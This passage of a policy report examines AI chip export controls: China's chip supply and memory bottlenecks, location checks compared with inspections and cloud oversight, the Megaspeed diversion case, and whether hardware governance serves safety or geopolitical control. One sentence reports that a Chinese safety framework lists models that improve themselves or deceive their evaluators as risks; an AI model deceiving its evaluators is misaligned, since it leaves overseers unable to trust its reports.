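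In a law for fiscal year 2013, Congress allowed satellites to return to Commerce's rules starting in November 2014, but it kept the ban on sales to China. A European satellite with even one specially designed American connector would still need a US license to go there, which officials would refuse by default. Hoffner notes that China had been the main market for "ITAR-free" satellites, so the obstacle remained for most of those customers.

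The satellite controls also offer supporters of governance features a possible precedent for treating allies and China differently. In 2011, the Pentagon reviewed 1,935 license applications for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions, and only 0.3% were denied or returned. The Departments of Defense and State concluded that the United States could relax controls on allies while keeping them on China. A location check might allow a similar division for chips, but it would add a device that customers had to accept, whereas the satellite reform removed license requirements.

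Satellite buyers could also turn to established European manufacturers. Whether AI chip buyers have a comparable alternative depends mostly on China.

### Who supplies China's AI chips

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to a report by the market research firm IDC. Reuters saw the report and described it in Baptista and Pan's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Todd Tiahrt, the former congressman who voted for the satellite rule, cites the figure in Townhall as a warning against new chip controls. Most of the 2025 figures below are calculated from IDC's percentage changes.

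| AI chips shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 1,210,000 | 678,000 |
| Huawei | more than 300,000 | 572,000 |
| All GPUs | about 1,340,000 | 991,000 |
| All other AI chips | about 570,000 | 1,016,000 |
| Total | about 1,910,000 | 2,008,000 |

Nvidia shipped roughly 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier. Shipments of chips other than GPUs, nearly all of them from Huawei and three other Chinese companies, rose by about 450,000. By number of chips, Chinese suppliers replaced most of what Nvidia lost.

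IDC puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 34% for the half-year. Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor* gives 55% for all of 2025. Jensen Huang, however, has described the share as practically zero.

The two accounts may refer to different things. IDC counts all chips, including cheap ones, and does not specify which Nvidia models are in its total or whether it includes smuggled chips. Huang may have meant the advanced chips that Nvidia most wants to sell. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling licensed H200s. If Nvidia shipped chips at the same rate as in the first half of the year, the $2.4 billion it made in China from less advanced chips in the latest quarter comes to about $7,000 per chip, far below the price of an H100. So Nvidia could plausibly have a third of the market by number of chips but almost none of the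 market for the best ones.

Counting chips also makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is. Huawei shipped 84% as many chips in China as Nvidia did in the first half of 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that the computing power Huawei produces worldwide is under 4% of Nvidia's.

### Why Chinese companies can't simply make more

China has trouble with both the factories needed to print an AI chip's very fine circuits and the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly.

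The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Ansari cites one assessment that China is "generations behind" in this technology, while another describes Chinese chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs. Chinese factories can make useful chips with older equipment, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to keep benefiting from denser circuits that Huawei cannot get.

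The number of processors is no longer the tightest limit on Huawei's production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, could process 45,000 advanced silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline scenario, Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of these.

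High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate advanced HBM, and the United States tightened controls on its export to China in December 2024. Chinese chipmakers have since relied increasingly on grey-market memory, which typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Huawei raised the indicated price of its most advanced AI card by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000).

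*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November. Huawei sells chips with its own brand of HBM but has not disclosed who makes it. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to use only Chinese-made memory, its output of computing power could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

While memory is this scarce, a stronger incentive does little to raise output. Suppose Huawei has enough memory for 1.2 million chips a year and customers for 1.5 million. If a governance feature on Nvidia's chips brought Huawei another 300,000 orders, Huawei could charge more, but it would still make 1.2 million chips.

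Higher prices reward investment in new memory factories, so the effect could come later. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow through 2030 as Chinese production grows. Huawei's main problem would then be its chips' performance, which Epoch AI expects to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

The risk of speeding up rival chip industries favors location checks over redesigned chips. Nvidia could require a software location check now, when Chinese companies can't expand much in response. Redesigned chips with off-switches would arrive in mid-2028 at the earliest. By then Chinese companies may be able to meet more of any extra demand, and an off-switch would give buyers a stronger reason to look for alternatives than a location check would.

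### Whether Beijing needs another reason

The Chinese government already requires companies to get approval before importing Nvidia chips that comply with US rules, and presses them to switch to Chinese suppliers, as the H20 episode showed. Even if the US government promised never to require governance features, the Chinese government would still want to build its own chip industry and would still worry about American export bans.

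China's incentive to replace Nvidia chips could still grow. Chinese buyers took 678,000 of them in half a year, and Beijing allowed many of those purchases. A visible off-switch might persuade officials to stop approving them. It would also help officials who want a faster break with Nvidia prevail over companies that want the better chips.

An effective location check could also strengthen the incentive to develop rival chips. Diverted chips may provide about a third of China's AI computing power. Each chip the check kept out would leave a Chinese company with unmet demand, and some of that demand would go to Huawei. Any other method of enforcing export controls, including hiring more inspectors, would have the same effect if it worked, so this is an argument against the check only for someone who would prefer to let the smuggling continue.

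### What Chinese firms did after an earlier rule

The best evidence that controls spur innovation in China comes from a different kind of control, the 2007 US restrictions on exports to China of civilian products that could have military uses. BIS had proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

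After 2007, the affected firms' imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5% from the earlier average. Their imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The firms' spending on research and development rose by 49.1% relative to the comparison group, and their patent applications rose by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their patent applications in those technologies.

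The comparison is more informative than a before-and-after count because both groups were exposed to China's general growth. But it isn't a randomized experiment, since BIS chose which products to drop partly by their military use and by whether other countries sold them, and either could affect how Chinese firms later invested. Liu and colleagues checked their results by matching similar firms.

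Critics of bans can cite this study with some confidence, but it is much weaker evidence against a governance feature. The firms in the study lost their supply, while a company that accepts a location check still gets its chips. Patents and research spending also don't show how many products the firms later made. A Chinese memory company could file hundreds of patents and still be years from making high-bandwidth memory in volume.

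Other work on export controls is less conclusive. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation, while very loose ones let smuggling continue. That is a reason to look for a middle course, but a government would still have to work out where its own controls fall between those extremes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a historical summary that found no "substantial evidence" that Cold War controls had significantly affected Soviet technology. It also cites a 2024 report in which Reinsch and two colleagues warned that Chinese companies would design out American technology or work around it. Reinsch was wrong that the lost satellite business would never return, but American satellite makers didn't face a rival government determined to replace them.

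### Easier access or visible control

Supporters argue that hardware features permitting more exports would weaken the incentive to replace American chips, because a country that can reliably buy Nvidia's best chips has less need to make its own. Critics answer that any visible control strengthens that incentive by reminding buyers that they depend on Washington.

Both effects could occur at once. Let $a_0$ be the yearly chance that a buyer loses access to American chips without the feature, and $a_1$ the chance with it. Let $L$ be what losing access would cost and $f$ the yearly cost that the buyer attaches to the feature itself, including any fear of being watched or shut down. The feature makes American chips more attractive if

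$$(a_0 - a_1)L > f.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing access would cost a Malaysian cloud company $100 million, and that a location check cuts the yearly chance of this from 10% to 4%. The check is then worth $6 million a year to the company. If the company values the check's burden at only $1 million a year, it has less reason to look for another supplier. An off-switch that the company would pay $20 million a year to avoid would give it more reason to look.

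The supporters' argument therefore depends on the US government making access more secure, which it has not clearly done for any governance feature so far. If officials add the check and keep every other restriction, $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal, and the check only adds a burden.

The ban that Congress is considering on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would apply whether or not the chips could prove their location. Even if the US allowed the sales, China could refuse the imports. Governance features are therefore unlikely to weaken China's drive to make its own chips. They might strengthen it a little, and an off-switch would do so more than a location check.

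### Separating the effects

The evidence from the next few years will be hard to interpret because several measures overlap. BIS's new license requirements and Nvidia's software requirement for foreign neoclouds came 11 days apart. The Chip Security Act is moving through Congress alongside the Blackwell ban and the MATCH Act, which would tighten limits on chipmaking tools. Beijing's import approvals also continue.

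Total Chinese chip production can't settle whether the Chip Security Act speeds up China's chip industry. If Huawei's shipments double again in 2027, the act's critics can blame the act, while its supporters can blame the ban on better chips or Beijing's policy. If shipments stall, Huawei might just have run out of memory chips.

### Buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia

Buyers outside China provide clearer evidence about the effect of controls, because their governments aren't trying to exclude American chips. They also more closely resemble the satellite customers of the 2000s, many of whom were in friendly countries and disliked the licensing rules. Tiahrt warns that such buyers may bypass the United States, but he gives no figures for how many have.

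At present, a Malaysian or Emirati company would have trouble finding enough Chinese chips because it would have to compete with customers like ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The shortage is severe enough that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, gave ByteDance chips it had set aside for its own use.

A buyer that switched to Huawei to avoid a location check would pay more for older performance. If Huawei trails Nvidia by three to four years, its best chip of late 2026 is roughly comparable to Nvidia's chips of 2022 or 2023, which include the H100. Huawei's card costs about $37,000 in China, against $25,000 for an H100. Few companies would pay that difference, though a government might for a small number of sensitive systems.

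Gulf and Southeast Asian buyers may also differ in how they respond. A Malaysian neocloud that turns to Huawei could be reacting to the November license rule, Nvidia's software or both. A Gulf neocloud faced fewer new rules in November because its country was not among those added. If it starts buying Chinese chips, Nvidia's software is a more likely explanation, though the November rule's limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies could also have affected it.

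Because Nvidia's requirement applies only to neoclouds, researchers could also check whether Gulf neoclouds turn to Chinese suppliers faster than local telephone companies and universities that buy chips for their own use. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, Commerce could allow a better test by requiring location checks in some countries a year before others.

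## Chip features compared with inspections and cloud oversight

A governance feature is worth building into a chip only if it does something better than older methods can. Governments can already send inspectors to count and examine chips, and require cloud companies to identify their customers and report large computing jobs.

Congress may let officials choose between chip features and inspections. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require only one of about four kinds of "chip security mechanism" for each chip, and the Commerce Department would decide which. A location check would count, and so would periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips. Commerce could therefore carry out the act, which is best known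 for chip tracking, without requiring any change to the chips.

### What each method can detect

A cloud company has to know who is paying, how many chips each customer rents and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats such companies as intermediaries in AI regulation and examines whether they could verify customers' identities, classify the work they run and account for the computing power they use. An inspector learns different things, such as whether a chip is in the building and whether anyone has opened it.

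| | Chip features | Inspections | Cloud oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can detect | Which chip is replying, roughly where it is and, with more research, how much it has computed | Whether particular chips are present and intact | Who rents the chips, how many and for how long |
| Cost at scale | Low for a location check in software, high for redesigned chips | Grows with the number of sites | Mostly staff time at cloud companies |
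| Speed | Minutes to days | Weeks or months between visits | Can stop a customer before work starts |
| Secrets exposed | Few for location, more for reports on the work itself | Whatever an inspector can see on site | Customer records, which the cloud company already holds |
| Whom one must trust | Whoever runs the verifier and guards the keys | The inspectors and the purchase records | The cloud company |
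| How it fails | Copied keys, chips kept offline, remote rental | Advance warning, borrowed chips, refused entry | Shell companies, dishonest operators, owners who use their own chips |

Cloud companies deal directly with the users who rent their chips, but a company that uses its own chips has no outside provider to report what it does with them. Chip features and inspections work the same way whether the owner rents out its chips or uses them itself, but neither helps much in identifying who is behind a computing job.

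### Sixty chips out of 10,000

Suppose the Malaysian company from the earlier example has secretly sold 500 of its 10,000 chips, or 5%. An inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random from the purchase records and asks to see those chips. The chance that at least one is missing is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%.$$

The size of the site hardly matters, so checking 60 chips would also be enough at a site that should have 100,000. Smaller thefts are harder to find. If only 100 of the 10,000 chips were missing, the same inspection would detect a missing chip 45% of the time. The inspector also has to choose the chips from the purchase records, because a sample taken from the racks would include only chips that are still there.

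Sampling makes inspections fairly cheap. At ten minutes per chip, checking 60 chips takes ten hours, while checking all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700. If two officers spend two days on each visit, including travel, visiting 200 data centers four times a year would take 3,200 working days, or about 15 full-time officers. At $300,000 each (another invented figure), they would cost $4.5 million a year, less than 2% of the price of the company's 10,000 chips. BIS had only one officer in the region in mid-2025, but Congress could pay for 15.

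The calculation fails if the company can borrow chips. With a few days' warning, it could truck in 500 from another data center, relabel them with the missing serial numbers and send them back after the visit. On average only three of the 60 chosen chips would be missing, so a few spares, relabeled as the missing ones, could be enough.

Rehman objects that the House bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at very short notice. Surprise inspections would make it harder for a company to borrow chips for an inspection, but one with a second site nearby could still do it.

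An unforgeable chip identity solves this problem better. The inspector gives each chosen chip a new random number to sign, and a borrowed chip can't produce the missing chip's signature. The check doesn't need an internet connection. Without unforgeable identities, inspectors would have to visit both data centers on the same day.

Inspections can catch a smuggler who defeats location checks with copied keys, because an inspector who asks to see the original chips will find them missing.

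Inspectors can also use location checks to choose which sites to visit. Suppose 10 of the 200 data centers have sold chips illegally, and BIS can make 40 visits. Random visits would reach two of the 10 on average. If location checks flagged 40 sites, including eight of the 10, visiting the flagged sites would reach all eight. The other 32 visits would be to honest companies with faulty connections or chips still in storage.

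Sometimes one method can replace the other. If officials can make unannounced visits to a large site every few weeks and check signatures there, a remote location check adds little except earlier notice that chips have moved. For a site with 50 chips on a distant island, the remote check may be the only one anyone is willing to pay for.

### Megaspeed's unopened boxes

Inspectors can check a signature only if the chip has power, and a server in a shipping box has none. This mattered in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud spun off from a Chinese gaming company. It rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to customers including the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

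Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to an account of Malaysian and Indonesian customs records carried by MEXC. This came to about 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs when they visited Megaspeed's data centers. The gap could be innocent, since the other chips might have been in storage, at another site or delivered after the visit.

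The US Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department summarized in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers checked the company in person and interviewed its chief executive.

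Jensen Huang testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 about Nvidia's own inspections. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* reports that he said the teams Nvidia sent to Malaysia had found no evidence to support the claims of diversion. But some of the equipment was still in boxes, and he said servers often stay boxed for weeks or months before installation. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* quotes him as saying Nvidia came to believe that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025.

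The list did not end the supply. More than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to a New York Times investigation described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. Nvidia has not explained why. A senator asked Huang when Nvidia had told Commerce about its decision to stop sales, and he said he didn't know the details.

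BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other entities on November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. It cited a "significant risk" that they were diverting advanced chips or would do so, Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would have little effect because it left out a provision on foreign-made goods. BIS replied that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

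Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The company denies wrongdoing, prosecutors have announced no charges against it, and Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof. Bloomberg found a Blackwell rack listed as loan collateral at a Shanghai data center with ties to Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang). But Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* notes that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the rack there.

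### What a location check would have added

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software became generally available only after most of these events. If Megaspeed's chips had been subject to a location check from the start, the ones still in boxes would not have replied. Officials could have concluded very little from that in the first few weeks. By December 2025, however, most of the Blackwell chips had been in the region for more than six months. If Nvidia had required every chip to reply within 90 days of delivery, it would have known exactly which chips had not replied and could have asked to see them.

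The check might also have helped Megaspeed. If all its chips were running in Malaysia and Indonesia, their replies would have been much better evidence of that than a visit that covered only some of the boxes.

The Shanghai rack is a harder case because its owner could have kept it off the internet. The verifier would then have known only that 72 chips had stopped replying or never started. Bloomberg entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, but Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A register linking each chip's identity to its buyer could have identified the rack's owner, but it would have to record every resale, because servers often pass through several companies. The House bill would allow Commerce to keep such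 records but not require it to, which Rehman considers a mistake.

A location check would not have exposed the $800 million of hardware that arrived after the no-sale decision, because those chips could have responded to the check from a Malaysian data center where they were legally allowed to be. To detect those shipments, Nvidia needed to check the buyer's name against its own list.

The case also bears on who should run the verifier. Huang acknowledged that he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about his personal relationship with Alice Huang. That is a good reason to send the results of location checks to someone other than the seller, although it doesn't show that the relationship affected any inspection.

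### Renting chips that never leave Malaysia

Until November 2026, US rules let a Chinese company rent time on a chip in another country rather than smuggle it in, as Thairath Online explained in its account of Megaspeed's business. Because the chip never moves, neither an inspector's count nor a location check detects this use.

Renting chips remotely could provide a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to an IFP estimate cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Reuters reviewed records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed's deals. One entry was a $1.52 billion order from a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba for 440 Blackwell systems, under an agreement to supply computing power from data centers abroad. But the records do not show who used the chips or whether they did so from China, according to Business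 Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*.

The Commerce Department's rule of November 19 addresses this by requiring a license when an exporter knows that the chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give a company headquartered in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's speed, which The Vanguard USA reports is equal to about 750 H100s.

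If a data center begins renting more than the limit to a Chinese company after the sale, its operator needs authorization for the chips it already owns. Operators that were doing this before the rule came out have 90 days from the date it took effect, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license. According to National Law Review, if an operator can't or won't disclose enough about its customers, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

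Commerce had used a similar method in January 2026, when it set conditions for selling chips to China itself. The conditions require the buyer to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), Nvidia lobbied against extending such limits to data centers outside China, arguing that they would backfire on the United States.

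A customer could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips at each of 14 data centers, for a total of 9,800. The rule counts sites together if they share computing resources or workloads, as they would in a joint training run. But if 14 different companies own the sites, each company may know only about the 700 chips at its own site.

If each chip had a governance feature that signed a record of the chip's work and the chips it worked with, a verifier could discover that the 14 rentals were one job. The verifier could also catch an operator that rented out 5,000 chips and reported 700. But this metering still needs research, and the signed record would not reveal that a Singaporean customer was a front for a Chinese one.

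### Evaluators inside AI companies

The embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei proposed in September could more easily find out what a training run is for, because they could read the plans and question the engineers. Neither location checks nor a cloud company's billing records can substitute for that access. However, the evaluators would also see more secrets than anyone else involved, and they could examine only the companies that let them in.

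Inspection by an evaluator works much better for checking a promise by an American AI company than for investigating smuggling. But the evaluator might still not learn about a data center the company kept hidden. Comparing signed counts from the chips with sales records could help confirm that the evaluator had seen all of the company's computing.

### Whether the older methods are enough

Skeptics can use the Megaspeed case to argue that governments don't need chip features. Investigators became suspicious in 2024 using ordinary methods, and journalists later found a large gap between customs records and what Nvidia's staff had seen. Nvidia noticed the boxes because it sent people to look. The long delays came afterwards, when Nvidia's hardware kept arriving at a company on Nvidia's no-sale list and BIS took until November 2026 to blacklist that company. The New York Times found that only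 about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance. More location data would not have made up for having so few people to act on it.

On this view, governments should hire more inspectors, keep better sales records and enforce the November rule, all of which can start with chips already in use. Host governments can also help by collecting data. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. If 10,000 chips and their cooling need about 12 megawatts when running, the operator of a site that imported that many but draws only 4 megawatts should have to explain the difference.

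The best reply is that inspections and cloud oversight need cooperation from the people under suspicion. Megaspeed could keep Nvidia's staff away from its boxes, and because it was also the cloud company, cloud oversight would have relied on it to report its own customers honestly. A company can also refuse a location check, but its chips then stop responding, and the verifier can see how many and for how long without entering the building. BIS could make further sales conditional on an explanation.

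The case for chip features is convincing for location checks and signed identities, which cost little, work with much of the existing hardware and make inspections more reliable. The case for redesigning chips to catch smugglers is much weaker, because 15 more inspectors would cost far less and could start work years sooner. Redesigned chips would add the most in a rival state's data centers, where inspectors may not get in and the cloud company answers to the rival government. However, the owners of those data centers also have the most time and the best equipment to defeat the chips' protections.

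## Safety measure or instrument of geopolitical control

A state is unlikely to allow a rival's governance features into its data centers if it thinks they exist only to give the rival an advantage. It can't determine their purpose from the circuits alone, because the same meter, throttle and signature check could enforce different rules. An operating license could stop every chip in the world from joining a training run above an agreed size, or it could stop only the chips that Chinese companies own. The state would also need to know which rule the license enforces and who controls it.

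### Four tests

Four questions help to separate a safety measure from an instrument of control:

1. **What does the feature check?** A safety rule looks for a dangerous activity, such as a very large training run. A location rule allows a computation in Texas and forbids the same one in Shanghai.
2. **Whom does the rule bind?** If training a certain model is dangerous, it is also dangerous when the supplier's own companies do it.
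3. **Who decides?** One government can change a rule to suit itself. Several rival governments can block each other from doing so.
4. **Can the bound party verify the verifier?** It needs to confirm that the feature measures only what its designers claim, and that the verifier reports the results honestly.

The tests apply to how a rule works, not to why people support it. A legislator might vote for an even-handed rule hoping it will hurt China more. A rule that fails the tests isn't necessarily wrong, since a government can have good reasons to keep chips from a hostile military. But a rival has little reason to accept such a rule voluntarily.

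### Location checks on exported chips

A location check on exported American chips does badly on the first three tests. It shows where a chip is, but not how dangerous its use is. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act, as Rehman quotes it, covers chips exported or transferred "to or within a foreign country". An American company would therefore need the checks at its data center in Malaysia but not at one in Virginia. Congress and the Commerce Department would decide everything else.

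The check does better at letting a chip's owner verify the verifier's work. Nvidia has published the code of its monitoring agent, and the owner can time the chip's replies as easily as the verifier can. If the server signed a receipt for every reply, the owner would also have evidence against a false report that the chip had stopped replying. But the owner can't see what officials do with the results or be sure that later firmware won't add a way to shut the chip down.

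### A duty to report large training runs at home

Congress could require every company in the United States to report training runs above a certain number of operations. No federal law currently requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, though some states have such laws, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

This reporting duty would apply to an activity, although size is only a rough guide to danger, and it would bind the supplier country's own firms. One government would still decide, which matters more for a Malaysian company under an American export rule than for a company at home, where it can sue and voters can replace the legislators. The company would write the reports itself, so it would know what it was revealing, but it would have to trust officials to keep them secret.

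China already has domestic rules of this general kind. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A newer Chinese safety framework lists as risks models that improve themselves or deceive their evaluators, but it is only guidance. The rules Zhao describes apply to companies and their models, not to chips. Neither government would learn anything from the other's domestic reports unless the two agreed to share them.

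### A scheme that several governments run

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how rival governments could jointly control the sealed flexHEG design. The chips could check the size of a training run or confirm that a developer had carried out agreed safety evaluations. A small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, would all have to sign any change to the rules. If they disagreed, a majority could extend the existing rules, so that no single government could gain leverage by threatening to let them expire.

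Whether the scheme is even-handed depends on which chips have the hardware. Aarne and Petrie distinguish "comprehensive" deployment, on all new data-center AI chips, from "targeted" deployment, which might cover only chips going to countries the supplier distrusts. Targeted deployment could restrict only foreign users, even if the hardware were identical to that used in comprehensive deployment.

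One proposal for making the chips trustworthy to everyone is to station representatives of each bloc in the factories and closely examine perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, but if they had tampered with only 100, the chance would be less than 10%. One compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system, so sampling would have to be combined with other safeguards, such as assigning devices to customers at random.

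Shared control also weakens the rules because every approver has a veto. The government most willing to take risks can block any rule stricter than it would accept.

| Test | Location checks on exported US chips | US duty to report large training runs | Scheme run by several governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks a dangerous activity | No | Yes, roughly | Yes |
| Binds the supplier's own firms | Only for chips abroad | Yes | Yes, if all new AI chips have the hardware |
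| Several governments decide | No | No | Yes |
| Bound party can verify the verifier | Partly | Mostly | On paper |

### Different reasons for supporting the same check

Many US legislators say openly that they support location checks because they want to deny China computing power. Eastland reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, summarizing the three chip bills before Congress, said America should not send China chips or the equipment to make them, and that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". She and Senator Jim Banks called for passing bills that would "cut off the various pathways through which China accesses advanced chips", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

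The Center for AI Safety is best known for a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Yet the center argues for the Chip Security Act mainly by citing Chinese military use, human rights abuses and America's lead in what it calls "the AI race". It doesn't present location checks as preparation for a safety agreement. Its approach may be a sensible way to win votes in Congress, but it would give a Chinese official little reason to see the checks as a safety measure.

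Other writers connect the two aims. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for governments to track AI chips now so that they can still restrain AI development later. It suggests requiring new chips to prove their location in order to function, which goes well beyond the Chip Security Act. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend both developing verification technology for "mutually distrustful parties" and extending the US lead over China. They expect a longer lead to give more time for managing risks and to strengthen America's position in negotiations. On this view, denying China chips is itself a safety measure, provided that American companies use the extra time to make AI safer, which a location check would not make them do.

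Chinese officials object to the controls but not to discussing safety. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called US export controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he also called the AI dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. His complaints correspond to the tests of whom a rule binds and who decides.

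A rule could pass all four tests and still face another Chinese objection. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* says Beijing opposes measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. According to the Center for AI Safety, the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%. A cap on the size of each training run would apply equally to both countries, but the United States could carry out five times as many runs at the limit.

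### Importing countries and concentrated power

Countries that import their chips have reason to worry about rules made in Washington or Beijing. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to AI models without offering an alternative makes poorer countries more dependent on foreign cloud companies. He cites research that found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. Of these regions, 49 were in the United States and China, and 52 were in the rest of the world.

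Even so, Gomes favors building attestation into chips, including the flexHEG design, under an international body with a role like the IAEA's. He sees the hardware as a way to let more countries use powerful models safely. His position suggests that people who object to governance features on sovereignty grounds might accept them if importing countries had a say in the rules.

*The Closing Window* recommends limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large data centers, which governments can track more easily. A Brazilian university could still get computing power, but a foreign cloud company and the government that regulates it could cut off its access without an off-switch in the chip.

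The flexHEG proposal would give importing countries little say. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, so a country such as Malaysia would share a veto with others. If the American and Chinese blocs each supplied part of the hardware, other countries could trust the hardware only if they trusted the blocs not to collude.

Critics of concentrated power worry about any body, even an international one, that can decide who may use computing power. Fist and colleagues say governments should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Aarne and Petrie concede that a worldwide system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse".

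Some proponents argue that a system used only for verification wouldn't let governments shut down any chips, and that owners could refuse an illegal demand for information. For operating licenses, they propose that a signature from any one of several major states be enough to keep a chip running, so shutting it down would require all of those states to refuse.

Letting any one of several governments license a chip protects its owner from a single hostile government. But if the United States and China could both issue licenses, each could always keep its own chips running. The off-switch would work against companies and smaller states that had lost the support of every issuer, but not against the two governments most able to build dangerous AI.

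### Export enforcement as a stepping stone

Supporters of location checks also argue that export enforcement will develop technology that safety agreements will need later. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, say export enforcement offers a chance to test verification methods where they are already useful. Aarne and Petrie likewise expect exported chips to be among the first uses of hardware verification, because one government can require it without first winning international trust.

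Some of the work would carry over to an agreement, which would need reliable chip identities, records of who owns which chips and people with experience of catching cheats. But of the ten methods that Avellar and Grunewald examine, only the delay-based location check uses a feature of the chip. The others include site visits, audits and a requirement that owners send back randomly chosen chips at short notice.

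Two methods for checking how customers use chips are to compare a customer's stated purpose with its business and to audit how much computing power cloud companies supply. An agreement poses the harder problem of measuring a secret training run without exposing its contents, which neither method can do. So export enforcement would mostly pay for developing ways to count chips.

Aarne and Petrie also doubt that commercial security designs would be good enough for use between rival governments. They think these governments may need to design the sealed enclosure together from the start.

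Funding for hardware governance also comes from outside export enforcement. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work on the flexHEG proposal in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). Harack finds that existing hardware could verify some agreements, though others would require major investment.

Stronger American control may follow location checks. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a license to operate advanced chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Each chip would have to verify its license before connecting. The bill could fund research on secure licensing that an agreement might use, but the US government alone would presumably issue the licenses.

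### Whether first use poisons the well

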